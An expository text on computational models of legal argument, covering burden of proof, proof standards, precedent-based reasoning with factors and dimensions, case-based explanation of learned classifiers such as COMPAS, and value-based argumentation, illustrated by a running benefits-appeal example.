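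Exceptions to everyday generalisations work differently from exceptions to legal rules. The city might argue that Anna cannot have sent the form, because letters sent to the city nearly always end up on file. If the city had to prove that she did not send it, she would only need to raise enough doubt about this generalisation, perhaps by showing that the mail room lost several letters that month. She would not have to prove that it lost hers.

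### Who must prove that Anna posted the form?

Before the board, the receipt turns out to be genuine, but it shows only that Anna posted an envelope to the city before the deadline. She says the form was inside. The city's mail register records an envelope from her that contained only a rent statement. If she did post the form, its absence is not her fault and the city has to pay.

| Evidence before the board | Anna must prove that she posted it | The city must prove that she did not |
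|---|---|---|
| None from either side | The city wins | Anna wins |
| The receipt, which the board finds good enough | Anna wins | Anna wins |
| The receipt and the register, equally convincing | The city wins | Anna wins |
| The receipt and the register, with the register clearly more convincing | The city wins | The city wins |

With no evidence, the burden of production determines the result. With balanced evidence, the burden of persuasion does.

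The parties can force the board to allocate the burden of production. When the city asks why anyone should believe that Anna posted the form, she can reply by asking why anyone should believe that she did not. Unless the board rules her question illegal, it must then assign the burden to one of them.

In the argument game for grounded semantics, the proponent carries the burden of persuasion on every point, since only the proponent needs stronger arguments and may not repeat them. Prakken changed the game so that each party is the proponent only of the statements that party must prove. If Anna must prove the posting, the register blocks her argument from the receipt, and she needs the board to say that the receipt is more convincing. If the city must prove that she posted nothing, she can answer the register by repeating her argument from the receipt, and the city may not repeat its own.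 So when the evidence is balanced and the board does not say which is more convincing, Anna loses if she has the burden and wins if the city has it.

Under the normal civil rule, Anna would probably have to prove that the missing form was not her fault. The city's rule lets it stop the benefit "unless" the claimant is not at fault, which makes her lack of fault an exception. If the rule instead let the city stop the benefit "if the claimant is at fault", the city would have to prove fault. A programmer could easily switch between these versions without noticing that the change affects who wins. Prakken therefore objects to deriving the burden of proof from the logical form of a rule alone. In his model, the adjudicator allocates the burden on legal grounds, and courts sometimes depart from the normal allocation for reasons of fairness. Anna could argue for such a departure because the city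 runs the mail room and controls the register. The city could reply that only she knows what she put in the envelope.

The board also needs to know how much better one side's evidence must be. Carneades, a later system by Gordon and colleagues, answers this with arithmetic. An audience gives each argument a weight. If w⁺ is the weight of the strongest usable argument for a statement and w⁻ the weight of the strongest one against it, three common standards look like this:

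- Preponderance of the evidence requires w⁺ > w⁻.
- Clear and convincing evidence also requires w⁺ > α and w⁺ − w⁻ > β.
- Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires all of this and w⁻ < γ.

The thresholds α, β and γ also come from the audience. If the receipt has a weight of 0.6 and the register 0.5, Anna has proved the posting by a preponderance of the evidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, she has not proved it by clear and convincing evidence, because the weights differ by only 0.1, which is less than β. The formulas show clearly what each standard requires, but the weights are hard to justify. Since only the strongest argument on each side counts, three equally good witnesses who each support a separate argument would help Anna no more than one.

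### A dispute over a tent

*Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes* (Prakken, 2007) applies the model to a real Dutch case from the 1970s. Prakken chose the case partly because it was routine, as he thought software for lawyers should handle the average case.

Van der Velde wanted to sell a large tent for 850 guilders, about 380 euros. His friend Nieborg could not afford it, but van der Velde let him use it anyway. Nieborg helped paint van der Velde's house, and Nieborg's wife helped with the housework. When Nieborg later said that they had worked off the price, van der Velde replied angrily that he had only lent them the tent. He came with a group of people, threw Nieborg's son out of the tent and took it away. A few months later, he sold it to van der Weg for the same price, which van der Weg's wife paid by doing housework. Nieborg sued van der Weg to get the tent back.

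Under Dutch law, a person who possesses a movable thing in good faith generally owns it. But someone who owned the thing less than three years ago, and lost it involuntarily, still owns it. Nieborg therefore had to establish that he had owned the tent when van der Velde took it. His lawyer started from the fact that the son was occupying it for the family and built a chain of three presumptions:

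1. A person who holds a thing presumably possesses it, which means holding it as an owner would.
2. A person who possesses a thing presumably does so in good faith.
3. A person who possesses a thing in good faith presumably owns it.

The lower courts did not let Nieborg apply the last presumption to the past and told him to prove his ownership directly. The Dutch High Court disagreed, so Nieborg had to show only that he had lost the tent involuntarily. Van der Weg then had to prove the loan, and not just leave the judge unsure about it, because the presumption of possession has an exception for people who began by holding a thing for somebody else, as a borrower does.

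Three witnesses described the violence, and van der Weg conceded it. To prove the loan, he relied on van der Velde and two other men, who testified that Nieborg had told them how grateful he was for the use of the tent. The judge believed them. The loan defeated the first step in Nieborg's argument, and van der Weg won.

In Prakken's reconstruction, however, Nieborg's claim ended up "in", so he should have won under the game's rules. The judge had not answered Nieborg's arguments that the two other men were insincere and that one of them had admitted not knowing whether the tent was on loan. He answered only the attack on van der Velde, whose testimony he considered reliable partly because the other two supported it. Prakken finds this reasoning flawed or at least incomplete, although Dutch law did not require the judge to explain why he believed a witness.

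The mismatch depends partly on how one reads the judgment. Nieborg had also argued that his work was payment for the tent, and the judge did not answer this directly either, but Prakken read an implicit priority argument into the judgment. He did not do this for the attacks on the two witnesses, because the judge had relied on those witnesses to support van der Velde. That distinction is sensible, but another analyst could have read the judgment more generously and found no mismatch. Prakken was also testing his own model, and he acknowledges that such reconstructions are partly subjective.

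Prakken concluded that dialogue games are better for analysing legal disputes than for regulating them. The replies and the "in" and "out" statuses captured the dispute fairly well, but the protocol did not match Dutch procedure. Dutch litigants exchange long documents with several lines of attack at once, and the law does not give the turn to whoever is losing. The game also made Prakken repeat moves, because each reply can target only one earlier move. When van der Weg conceded that Nieborg's son had occupied the tent, Prakken had to enter the concession twice, since Nieborg had used the fact in two arguments. This matters little to someone who studies a case afterwards, but it would annoy people arguing under such rules. Prakken thought the games might still suit face-to-face debates or conversations between a person and a computer.

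### A machine that is both party and judge

If the city replaced the appeal board with the same program that argues for the city, the program would be both Anna's opponent and her judge. Prakken stipulates that the adjudicator is neutral, but no rule of the game enforces this. The program could exclude Anna's receipt as late, make her prove the posting, and end the argumentation phase as soon as the city took the lead. She could not reply to any of these rulings. In the decision phase, it could add new arguments for the city while she had to stay silent.

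Requiring the program to answer every attack would help somewhat. It would catch the kind of omission that Prakken found in the tent case, and lack of time would not excuse a program from answering. But an answer can contain almost no reasoning. In the 500-euro example, the judge's only reason for preferring the plaintiff's evidence about the signature is that it convinced him. People may accept this from a judge with no stake in the outcome, but they have little reason to accept it from the city's own program.

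Prakken suggests an extension that would give Anna more protection. The parties could argue about whether a move is legal or who bears the burden of proof before the adjudicator rules on it, and the adjudicator would have to give reasons for the ruling, as for any other conclusion. Anna could then explain why the city should have to prove what arrived in its mail room, though her opponent would still make the final decision.

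Dividing the work between a program and people seems safer, as in Gordon's mediation system. Prakken distinguishes the rules of the game, which apply to any adjudication, from the law of a particular procedure, which the judge applies. A program could enforce the rules of the game even while it argues for the city, as long as Anna and the board can check its record of the moves. It could also list any unanswered attacks. People with no stake in the dispute would decide which evidence to admit, who must prove the posting, when the argument is over, and whether the receipt is more convincing than the register.

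## How can a decision be tested against earlier cases?

The appeal board has probably heard disputes like Anna's before. If it let another family keep its benefit in similar circumstances, she can ask for the same treatment, and the city will have to explain what makes her case different. Lawyers often argue this way when the wording of a rule, such as "not the claimant's fault", leaves the answer open.

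### Citing and distinguishing precedents

HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987, modelled such arguments for US trade secret disputes. It describes each case by its factors, facts that tend to favour one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees and weaker if the plaintiff told outsiders the secret. Meeting the conditions of a rule normally settles a matter, but neither of these facts does, so somebody has to weigh them. Many later systems adopted this way of describing cases, as van Woerkom (2025) notes in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, a doctoral thesis from Utrecht.

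An argument in HYPO has three steps. One side cites a precedent with the outcome it wants and points to the factors that the two cases share. The other side distinguishes the precedent by naming relevant differences, or cites a counterexample, which is a precedent with the opposite outcome. The first side then replies. A difference is relevant only if it makes the new case weaker than the precedent, either because the new case lacks a factor that supported the precedent's outcome or because it contains an opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

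CATO, which Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, can also downplay a difference between cases by using a hierarchy that links factors to more abstract ones. Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case partly because the defendant had deceived him, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee but deceived nobody. The new defendant can point out this difference. The plaintiff can reply that deception and bribery are both questionable ways to get a secret, so the difference is only one of detail.

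HYPO and CATO can argue for either side. They do not determine whether a judge who respects the precedents still has a choice.

### When a precedent forces the outcome

The philosopher John Horty answered that question with his result model of precedential constraint, which is the way earlier decisions limit later ones. Take a precedent with outcome *s*. Let S be the set of its factors that favour *s*, and O the set of its factors that oppose *s*. Let S′ and O′ be the corresponding sets for the new case. The precedent forces *s* in the new case if and only if

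S ⊆ S′ and O′ ⊆ O.

In words, the new case has every factor that supported *s* in the precedent and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Any remaining differences make the new case stronger for *s*, so lawyers would say that *s* follows a fortiori.

Suppose that Anna rang the city about her extra income before anyone there had noticed it, and that the board has already decided two similar cases. Three factors favour stopping the benefit: an amount above the limit (h), no form on file (n) and an earlier warning (w). Two favour continuing it: the claimant disclosed the income herself (c) and has a child at home (d).

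| Case | For stopping | For continuing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 | h, n | c | stop |
| Precedent 2 | h, n, w | c, d | continue |
| Anna | h, n | c, d | ? |

The city will cite precedent 1. Both of the precedent's factors for stopping the benefit are present in Anna's case, but her child is a factor for continuing it, and precedent 1 had no such factor. In the notation above, O′ is {c, d} and O is only {c}. Anna can therefore distinguish the precedent by d, so it does not force the board to stop her benefit.

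Precedent 2 does force "continue". The factors that supported that outcome, c and d, are both present in Anna's case. The factors against her, h and n, were also present in Precedent 2, along with a warning that Anna never received. If that family kept its benefit despite the warning, Anna should keep hers.

A set of cases is inconsistent when one case forces the opposite of the outcome in another. The two precedents are consistent because the family in precedent 2 had a child and the claimant in precedent 1 did not, so precedent 1 does not force "stop" in precedent 2, nor does precedent 2 force "continue" in precedent 1. The board would create an inconsistency if it stopped Anna's benefit.

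The outcome depends on Anna's child. If Anna lived alone, precedent 1 would require "stop". The city's rule does not mention children, but the board's earlier decisions have made them legally relevant, so Anna no longer needs a separate moral argument to mention hers.

The result model doesn't assign weights to the factors. Precedent 2 shows that c and d together outweighed h, n and w, but not by how much or which factor mattered most. One new factor against Anna, such as an unanswered letter from the city, would therefore leave the board free to decide either way.

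A precedent is easy to escape when there are many factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a trade-secret model with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, combinations, so almost any new case will differ from a given precedent in some way that a lawyer can use. The paper recommends comparing cases one issue at a time, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. No issue in its model depends directly on more than five factors or sub-issues, so 32 cases are enough to settle any one issue, and fewer than 150 would settle them all.

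Many facts also come in degrees. Horty later extended the model to dimensions, which are features with ordered values, such as the amount of extra income. In the extended model, a court or board must follow a precedent only if the new case is at least as favourable to the precedent's outcome on every dimension. If the family in precedent 2 had earned an extra 300 euros, Anna's 450 would be less favourable to "continue", and the board would no longer have to follow the precedent.

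### A dispute about hierarchies

Bench-Capon argues that models with factor hierarchies, which group factors under more abstract ones, sometimes bind a decision maker who ought to be free. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025), in *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint*, respond to his example of a family with two children. Max folded his clothes but was inattentive in class, and his mother let him have ice cream. Emma made her bed but interrupted her teacher. Emma could argue that both children behaved well at home and badly at school, and that Max's case shows that home matters more.

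Bench-Capon thinks her father could still reasonably refuse. Folding clothes may outweigh inattention even though making a bed does not outweigh interrupting a teacher. He thinks the hierarchical models don't capture this because they leave out how strongly each fact establishes the abstract factor above it.

Prakken and van Woerkom reply that much depends on how one describes the cases. If the description of Emma's case contains only the basic facts, Max's case does not require her father to give her ice cream, because she did not fold her clothes. If the description also records that her room was tidy, Max's case does require it. They also show that the problem disappears if one treats "behaved well at school" as a dimension. Emma behaved worse at school than Max, so her father may refuse. If she had only been inattentive, as Max was, he would have to give her the ice cream.

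This answers the example, but somebody now has to rank the facts. Bench-Capon had considered dimensions but preferred to convert their values into factors. That requires a cut-off point, which Prakken and van Woerkom say can be hard to identify. Bench-Capon also objects that abstract factors are not part of the law in common-law systems, where courts have to follow precedent. Prakken and van Woerkom do not claim the expertise to settle this, and argue only that a sensible legal system could give abstract factors such a role.

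A benefits board could face the same problem. Suppose it once treated a claimant as cooperative because he had answered all the city's letters. That decision helps Anna only if her phone call shows at least as much cooperation, and a hierarchy alone cannot settle whether it does.

### Treating training data as precedents

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, treat a learned model's training examples as precedents and use them to argue for the model's output. The method, later named a fortiori case-based argumentation (AF-CBA), needs the training data, the output in the case at hand, and the direction in which each feature tends to push the outcome. It does not need access to the model's internals, which are often secret or too complex to be informative.

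HYPO helps each side argue for the outcome it wants. AF-CBA starts with an outcome that a model has already produced. A program then argues for and against that outcome, using the argument game for grounded semantics. The proponent opens by citing a "best" precedent, which has the same outcome as the new case and a minimal set of relevant differences from it. The opponent can attack in three ways.

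| Opponent's attack | Proponent's possible replies |
|---|---|
| The new case lacks a factor that supported the outcome in the precedent | A similar factor takes its place, or the absence of an opposing factor makes up for it |
| The new case has an opposing factor that the precedent lacked | The precedent had a similar opposing factor, or a new supporting factor outweighs this one |
| Another precedent has the opposite outcome | Given the replies above, the cited precedent no longer differs from the new case in any relevant way |

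The argument that bribery is as bad as deception belongs in the first row. If, in addition, a competitor could have worked out the new plaintiff's secret by taking the product apart, the defendant can use the attack in the second row. The plaintiff might answer that in the precedent, too, people could have found the information elsewhere.

Now suppose the training data contain Anna's two precedents and the model's output is "stop". The dialogue would go as follows.

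1. The proponent cites precedent 1.
2. The opponent replies that Anna has a child at home and the claimant in precedent 1 did not.
3. The proponent says that the child makes no difference. No better reply is available, since Anna's case has no additional factor for stopping and lacks none of the precedent's factors for continuing.
4. The opponent also cites precedent 2.
5. The proponent replies that if the child makes no difference, precedent 1 fits Anna's case exactly.

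The proponent wins. The rules allow the proponent to dismiss a difference without giving a reason, and Prakken and Ratsma prove that this guarantees a winning strategy for any output that has a precedent to cite in the data.

Anna may therefore learn a lot from the assumptions behind a win, though nothing from the win itself. If a precedent forces the output, the proponent needs no assumptions. If the precedents force neither outcome, the dialogue shows which assumptions would force the output. If they force the opposite outcome, as they do here, one can accept the output only by making the set of cases inconsistent. Prakken and Ratsma admit that such a justification is weak, but it gives Anna an excellent objection because it shows that the city has to disregard her child and contradict precedent 2.

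An earlier method by Kristijonas Čyras and colleagues also built such dialogues from past cases, but it did not record which outcome each feature favours. So it could not detect when one case was stronger than another for some outcome but received the opposite outcome.

Van Woerkom showed that the proponent can win with a given precedent exactly when the precedent forces the output, or when the points on which the new case is better compensate for those on which it is worse. A program can check these conditions without playing the game, so the dialogue may be mainly a way to present the result. In the basic version, Anna can only read it. Prakken and Ratsma suggest that users could contribute their own knowledge and values, but leave this for later work.

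### Justifying an output without tracing the model

The dialogue uses a second, more interpretable model to justify the first model's output. Prakken and Ratsma accept that this justification may have nothing to do with how the first model produced the output, so the dialogue might never mention Anna's postcode even if it affected the recommendation.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a related objection to using a second model to explain a first. She argues that the second must be less accurate, because otherwise it could replace the first, and that its mistakes may distract people from correct predictions. For important decisions, she recommends models that people can understand directly. Prakken and Ratsma reply that AF-CBA makes no rival predictions. It takes the first model's output as given and works out what one must assume to justify it. They think the only way to find out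 which kind of system is better is to build and test both.

Their reply deals with Rudin's worry about rival predictions, but it doesn't help a claimant who suspects discrimination. Anna would need another method to find out whether her postcode affected the recommendation. The city would mislead her if it presented the dialogue as an account of what its model did.

One way to close this gap is to predict outcomes directly from the precedents. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) tried this on four data sets in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*. Their version needs a reason to dismiss a difference. A better value on one dimension makes up for a worse value on another only if the first dimension is ranked as more important. The program looks for a winning strategy for each outcome, and if it finds one for both or for neither, it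 chooses the more common outcome in the data.

The accuracy of this method was usually within a few percentage points of two standard learned models, decision trees and random forests. It often did worse than they did on measures that allow for uneven outcomes, especially on data about terrorist attacks. It did much better in cases where it could justify only one outcome. For those cases, it beat both models on these measures for three of the four data sets in cross-validation, but lost to both on a separate sample of university applicants. The gap has not closed completely, because Peters and colleagues derived the rankings from another learned model. Anna could at least read and dispute a ranking, which she could not do with most learned models.

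### Results on three data sets

Prakken and Ratsma tested the original method on data about edible and possibly poisonous mushrooms, telephone customers who stayed with or left a company, and applicants to a master's programme. They treated each case in turn as new and the rest as precedents. They used each feature's correlation with the outcomes to determine which outcome it favours.

| | Mushrooms | Customers | Applicants |
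|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Consistent cases | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases with a precedent that the opponent cannot distinguish | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

In more than nine cases out of ten, the proponent could cite a precedent that left the opponent no difference to point out, so most of the moves described above were unnecessary. This is expected in a large data set, where some earlier case nearly always had the same outcome with weaker support. In smaller samples of 500 cases per set, the opponent could distinguish precedents more often, but the proponent could usually reply by naming a compensating feature. Every best precedent required the proponent to dismiss a difference without a reason in only one of those 1,500 cases.

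Precedents could help identify a learned model's wrong predictions if they were harder to find for those predictions than for correct ones. For the applicants, a precedent without relevant differences was available for 95% of the model's correct predictions and 69% of its incorrect ones. For the customers, the figures were 97% and 94%, so finding such a precedent there barely helps to show whether a prediction is right.

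The large number of best precedents is also a problem because the choice among them is arbitrary, and a city could choose the one that makes its decision look most reasonable. Van Woerkom proposes a stricter test, in which a best precedent must differ from the new case on the fewest dimensions. If several precedents tie, the best are those with the most values identical to those of the new case. This reduced the averages to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. He calls the definition somewhat ad hoc, but it makes picking a convenient case much harder.

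He also tried determining the direction of each feature with a logistic regression instead, which considers all the features together. Among the customers, after he removed duplicates, this raised consistency from 59% to 96%. But the number of landmarks, which are cases whose outcome no other case forces, also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. Much of the gain in consistency may only reflect this rise, because precedents that rarely force an outcome will rarely contradict each other.

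Some features have no fixed direction. Van Woerkom's example is an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient. In a simplified version of these data, every case that met the conditions for the benefit was inconsistent, even though every outcome followed a clear rule. When he removed the features that lacked a fixed direction and adjusted the rule to match, consistency rose to 100%. A low consistency score can therefore result from a poor description of the cases rather than unequal treatment.

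### Precedents that contradict one another

Real data can be much less consistent than the applicant data. Van Woerkom used data from Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice to estimate a person's risk of reoffending. He first looked at whether 5,873 people had reoffended within two years, and found that only 8.1% of the cases were consistent.

A few unusual cases caused most of the inconsistency. One was a man of 23 with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, and another was a woman of 49 with no earlier offences who did. Under the result model, his case forces "will not reoffend" for about 4,000 people, and hers forces "will reoffend" for nearly 5,000. But people don't follow precedent when they reoffend or refrain from it. When van Woerkom replaced the outcomes in a simplified version of the data with a short rule's predictions of reoffending,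 consistency was 100%.

Anna should therefore ask what the outcomes in the city's training data record. If they record what officials decided about earlier claimants, she can reasonably demand similar treatment. If they record whether claimants turned out to have hidden income, they are evidence about how people behave, not precedents.

COMPAS scores are closer to decisions, because a program assigns them. Its developers have said that it uses regression models, and van Woerkom proved that a broad class of such models always gives fully consistent results. These models add up weighted inputs, so a person whose inputs all indicate at least as much risk as someone else's can never get a lower score. Yet the consistency of the raw scores was 0%. He thinks the most likely reason is that the published data lack some inputs that COMPAS used, such as a score for drug problems. Two people may then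 look alike in the data even though their full inputs differed. Anna would have the same difficulty if the city gave her incomplete records of earlier cases.

The test also showed that the published 1-to-10 COMPAS scores were not all on the same scale, although many studies had compared them as if they were. COMPAS converts raw scores to these scores by comparing each person with a reference group, and it also recommends a level of supervision. The recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the converted ones. Van Woerkom had proved that grouping scores in this way cannot increase consistency, so he looked for an error. He found that one person with a raw score of 0.14 had received a 7 and another with 0.11 had received an 8. The conversion must have used different reference groups, and some of those he reconstructed consisted almost entirely of men.

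Real decisions by officials are not very consistent either. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken (2024), in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, studied 30,584 decisions about whether people were medically fit to drive. Nearly half contained free text, which has no natural order, so a fortiori reasoning could handle only 15,843. An expert from the licensing office checked the direction of each feature. Of those 15,843 cases, 54.5% were consistent.

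They then compared four ways of predicting 7,630 further decisions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copy the decision in the most similar case | 91.8% |
| Follow the precedents if they force one outcome, and otherwise copy the most similar case | 91.2% |
| Follow the precedents if they force one outcome, and otherwise predict "fit" | 69.6% |
| Follow the precedents if they force one outcome, and otherwise predict "unfit" | 63.9% |

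The precedents forced a single outcome in only 2,926 cases, which explains the poor results in the last two rows. More surprisingly, the second method did slightly worse than similarity alone. Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame contradictory precedents, which sometimes forced the wrong outcome. They do not think the system should decide by itself, but staff at the office liked that it could show them where their decisions were inconsistent or had changed over time. A plain similarity measure cannot do this, because it does not record which outcome a feature favours.

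When precedents contradict each other, a program can defend almost any decision about an individual claimant. When Peters and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS data, they could justify either outcome in 86% of cases with one way of ranking the dimensions and in 97% with another. If the city's data were like this, Anna would get a well-argued case for stopping her benefit, but the program could have argued equally well for continuing it.

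Prakken and Ratsma reply that any method must handle some inconsistency, and that telling users about it helps. In their customer data, a learned model was also less accurate on the inconsistent cases, so a warning would give people a reason to look more closely. They also suggest showing users cases with the opposite outcome. It seems the city should do at least this for Anna.

Another option is to delete the cases that cause the most contradictions. Removing 3.2% of the applicants and 11.4% of the customers made those data sets consistent. This is risky when the cases are decisions about people. Suppose officials had stopped the benefits of ten families exactly like Anna's. Precedent 2 would contradict all ten decisions, and the easiest way to restore consistency would be to delete it, even if it was the only case in which anyone had considered the child.

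Courts have better ways to resolve such conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) takes into account when a court decided each case and how high the court ranks. It allows a later judge to discard a decision that ignored a higher court's precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) develops a formal logic based on the same idea. If precedent 2 came from the appeal board and the ten other decisions came from officials who ignored that precedent, the board's decision should prevail.

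Rank and date won't always resolve a conflict between precedents, since two officials in the same office may treat similar families differently in the same week. Anna could then no longer show that precedent requires the city to continue her benefit. The city couldn't defend its decision as settled practice either, so it would have to give another reason for treating her like the families who lost theirs.

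## How can people argue about a decision when their values differ?

If earlier cases leave the appeal board free to decide either way, Anna and the city can still argue about what the decision should achieve. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner brought this idea into AI and law in 1993, holding that when the factors support good arguments on both sides, a judge should choose the outcome that better serves the law's purposes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2021), in *Value-based Argumentation*, call such purposes values. The city may want to stop Anna's benefit out of fairness to taxpayers, while Anna wants to keep it for her child's welfare. Both may care about taxpayers and children and still disagree about what to do.

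### From an action to a value

In Walton's earlier scheme for arguments about what to do, an agent has a goal and an action is enough to achieve it, so the agent ought to perform the action. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, found the word "goal" too vague. Suppose someone in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia, and decides to catch the 1.30 train. If the goal is to reach London in time, driving would do as well. If it is to see the friend, they could meet at Heathrow. If it is to honour the friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

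Their own scheme therefore has five parts. In certain circumstances, an action brings about a result, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. The city could argue as follows.

| Part | The city's argument |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Anna earned an extra 450 euros, and no form is on file |
| Action | Stop her benefit for three months |
| Result | Anna loses the money, and other claimants hear about it |
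| Goal | Claimants report their extra income |
| Value | Fairness to taxpayers |

The scheme works for past actions as well as future ones, so the city can use it to defend what it has already done. Atkinson and colleagues derived sixteen critical questions from it, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon later added a seventeenth, about whether other people could change the result. The questions challenge four kinds of thing.

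| What they challenge | Critical questions | What Anna might say |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they possible? Is the action possible? | The form is on file, under a misspelt surname |
| Consequences | Will the action have this result? Will the result achieve the goal? Are the result and the goal possible? Could others change the result? | A penalty won't produce more forms if the post loses them |
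| Alternatives | Could another action achieve the same result, goal or value? Does this action rule out one that would promote another value? | A reminder letter would have been enough |
| Values | Does the goal promote the value? Is the value legitimate? Does the action harm this value or another as a side effect? Does it promote another value? | My child would suffer |

Atkinson and colleagues also sort the questions by how people could settle them. An investigation or an authority whom both sides accept can settle what is true. Agreeing on terms can clear up differences in how the two sides describe the case. Atkinson and colleagues recommend leaving disputes about what is best, which depend on preferences, until last. This order makes sense because finding the form, for example, would remove the need to weigh taxpayers against children.

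This classification is less convincing for the question of whether a value is legitimate, which it places among problems of language and description. Suppose the city says it wants to make an example of Anna, and she replies that a benefits office has no business making examples of people. She and the city understand each other but disagree about morals.

### A protocol for arguing about actions

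PARMA, short for Persuasive Argument for Multiple Agents, turns this scheme into a dialogue game with 25 moves. Five moves control the dialogue, for example by ending a turn or accepting a denial. The other 20 let a player ask about, state, or deny each part of the scheme, or deny that the part exists. Denying that a value exists means saying that it is not worth promoting.

Players can combine moves to make an objection more informative. Anna could deny that penalties make claimants report their income. She could also state what she thinks penalties do instead, such as making people afraid to contact the city, and add that this harms taxpayers. PARMA distinguishes seven versions of this attack. The players must agree on the circumstances before they discuss consequences. As in Prakken's game, each player's commitments are public.

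Atkinson and colleagues wrote a program in which two people could argue under PARMA. It checked whether each move was allowed, let the player choose another if it was not, and displayed both players' commitments so that they could see where they agreed and what they could attack. The program did not try to resolve disagreements. If a player refused to accept an attack, the dialogue could end there, with the source of the disagreement recorded.

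The program showed that people could hold such dialogues through a computer, but it was too hard for casual users. They needed to know the theory behind PARMA to find the moves that made up the objection they wanted to raise. The protocol was also so permissive that an uncooperative player could stall the discussion without breaking any rule. Atkinson and colleagues identified these likely problems by reflecting on their own prototype and did not measure them.

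Their next system, a web forum called PARMENIDES, hid the theory from users. It led them through the justification of an action and let them disagree at selected points. Each disagreement matched one of the attacks, so it was clear what a user rejected, and a database recorded which parts of the justification had the most support. Its designers considered it easier to use and later extended it to let users build an alternative argument. Anna would need that option, because the city's justification does not mention her receipt or her child.

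### Attacks that fail for some audiences

PARMA can show where Anna and the city disagree, but it doesn't determine which arguments survive. An ordinary argumentation framework does this, but it provides no way to choose between two arguments that attack each other. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) added values to the framework to resolve such conflicts. He took from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman the idea that an argument's strength depends on its audience. In a debate about taxes, for example, both sides may accept that higher taxes would increase equality and that lower taxes would encourage enterprise. Listeners who value equality more will support higher taxes, and those who value enterprise more will support lower ones.

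A value-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the attacks among them, a set of values, a function val that gives the value each argument promotes, and a set of audiences. Each audience has its own ranking of the values. An argument X defeats an argument Y for an audience if and only if

X attacks Y, and the audience does not rank val(Y) above val(X).

An attack fails when the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of the attacking one. It succeeds when both arguments promote the same value or the audience has no preference. To find out which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the failed attacks and then computes which arguments stand, as in an ordinary framework.

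Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify this with a distinction from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, whereas people act to make the world fit their desires. Letting a desire override a fact would be wishful thinking.

For Anna's case, take a new framework with four arguments:

- **A**: the city should stop the benefit, out of fairness to taxpayers.
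- **B**: the city should continue it for the sake of the child's welfare, because she could otherwise lose her home.
- **C**: no eviction can follow within three months, because the law forbids it.
- **D**: a recent amendment allows eviction after two months of unpaid rent.

A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The table shows which arguments two audiences accept as each one is added.

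| Arguments so far | Fairness ranked above welfare | Welfare ranked above fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B |
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | A, D | B, D |

With only A and B, each audience accepts the argument that promotes its preferred value. C then defeats B for everyone, because truth ranks above welfare. B was the only obstacle to A for the audience that puts welfare first, so that audience now accepts A without changing its values. D refutes C, since both are factual, and the two audiences disagree again.

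Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as both audiences here accept A before D is added. The term can mislead, because stopping the benefit may still be morally wrong. Anna could argue that her child would go without proper meals, or that three months of unpaid rent would lead to eviction in the fourth, and C rebuts neither argument.

She could also attack A with an argument that promotes the same value, fairness to taxpayers. If the city punishes people who admit to extra income, as she did by phone, fewer people will admit it, and taxpayers will lose more. Because both arguments promote the same value, hers defeats A for every audience until the city answers it.

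People who rank values in opposite orders can also agree on an action for different reasons. In a debate that Bench-Capon analyses, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. Hal's defence is that he had to save his life. One objection is that he violated Carla's property rights, and a possible reply is that he did not if he compensates her. Someone can argue against requiring compensation on the grounds that nobody should die for being too poor to pay.

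An audience that ranks life above property and one that ranks property above life both accept that Hal was justified. For the first, the objection about property is too weak to defeat his defence. For the second, compensation answers the objection. They disagree only about whether he has to pay compensation.

If taking the insulin endangered Carla's life, then, oddly, only people who rank property above life can accept Hal's defence, because only they accept the reply that proper compensation would remove the danger. People agree again once they know that Carla had plenty of insulin.

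Given an audience's ranking of the values, a program can usually compute the result quickly. Checking every possible audience can be much harder, since three values can be ranked in six ways and ten values in more than 3.6 million. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often only two.

### Arguing about the ranking

These calculations start from a fixed ranking, but people may not have one when they begin to argue. Searle thinks preferences typically result from reasoning about what to do. If a program asked Anna at the start to rank fairness and welfare, she might give an answer she would later withdraw.

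People can argue about the ranking itself. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) imagine a program that questions a user about a moral claim. When the user says that one right takes precedence over another, the program asks why, and the user's original claim is suspended until the user gives a reason for the preference. Under such a rule, the city could not win just by saying that fairness comes first.

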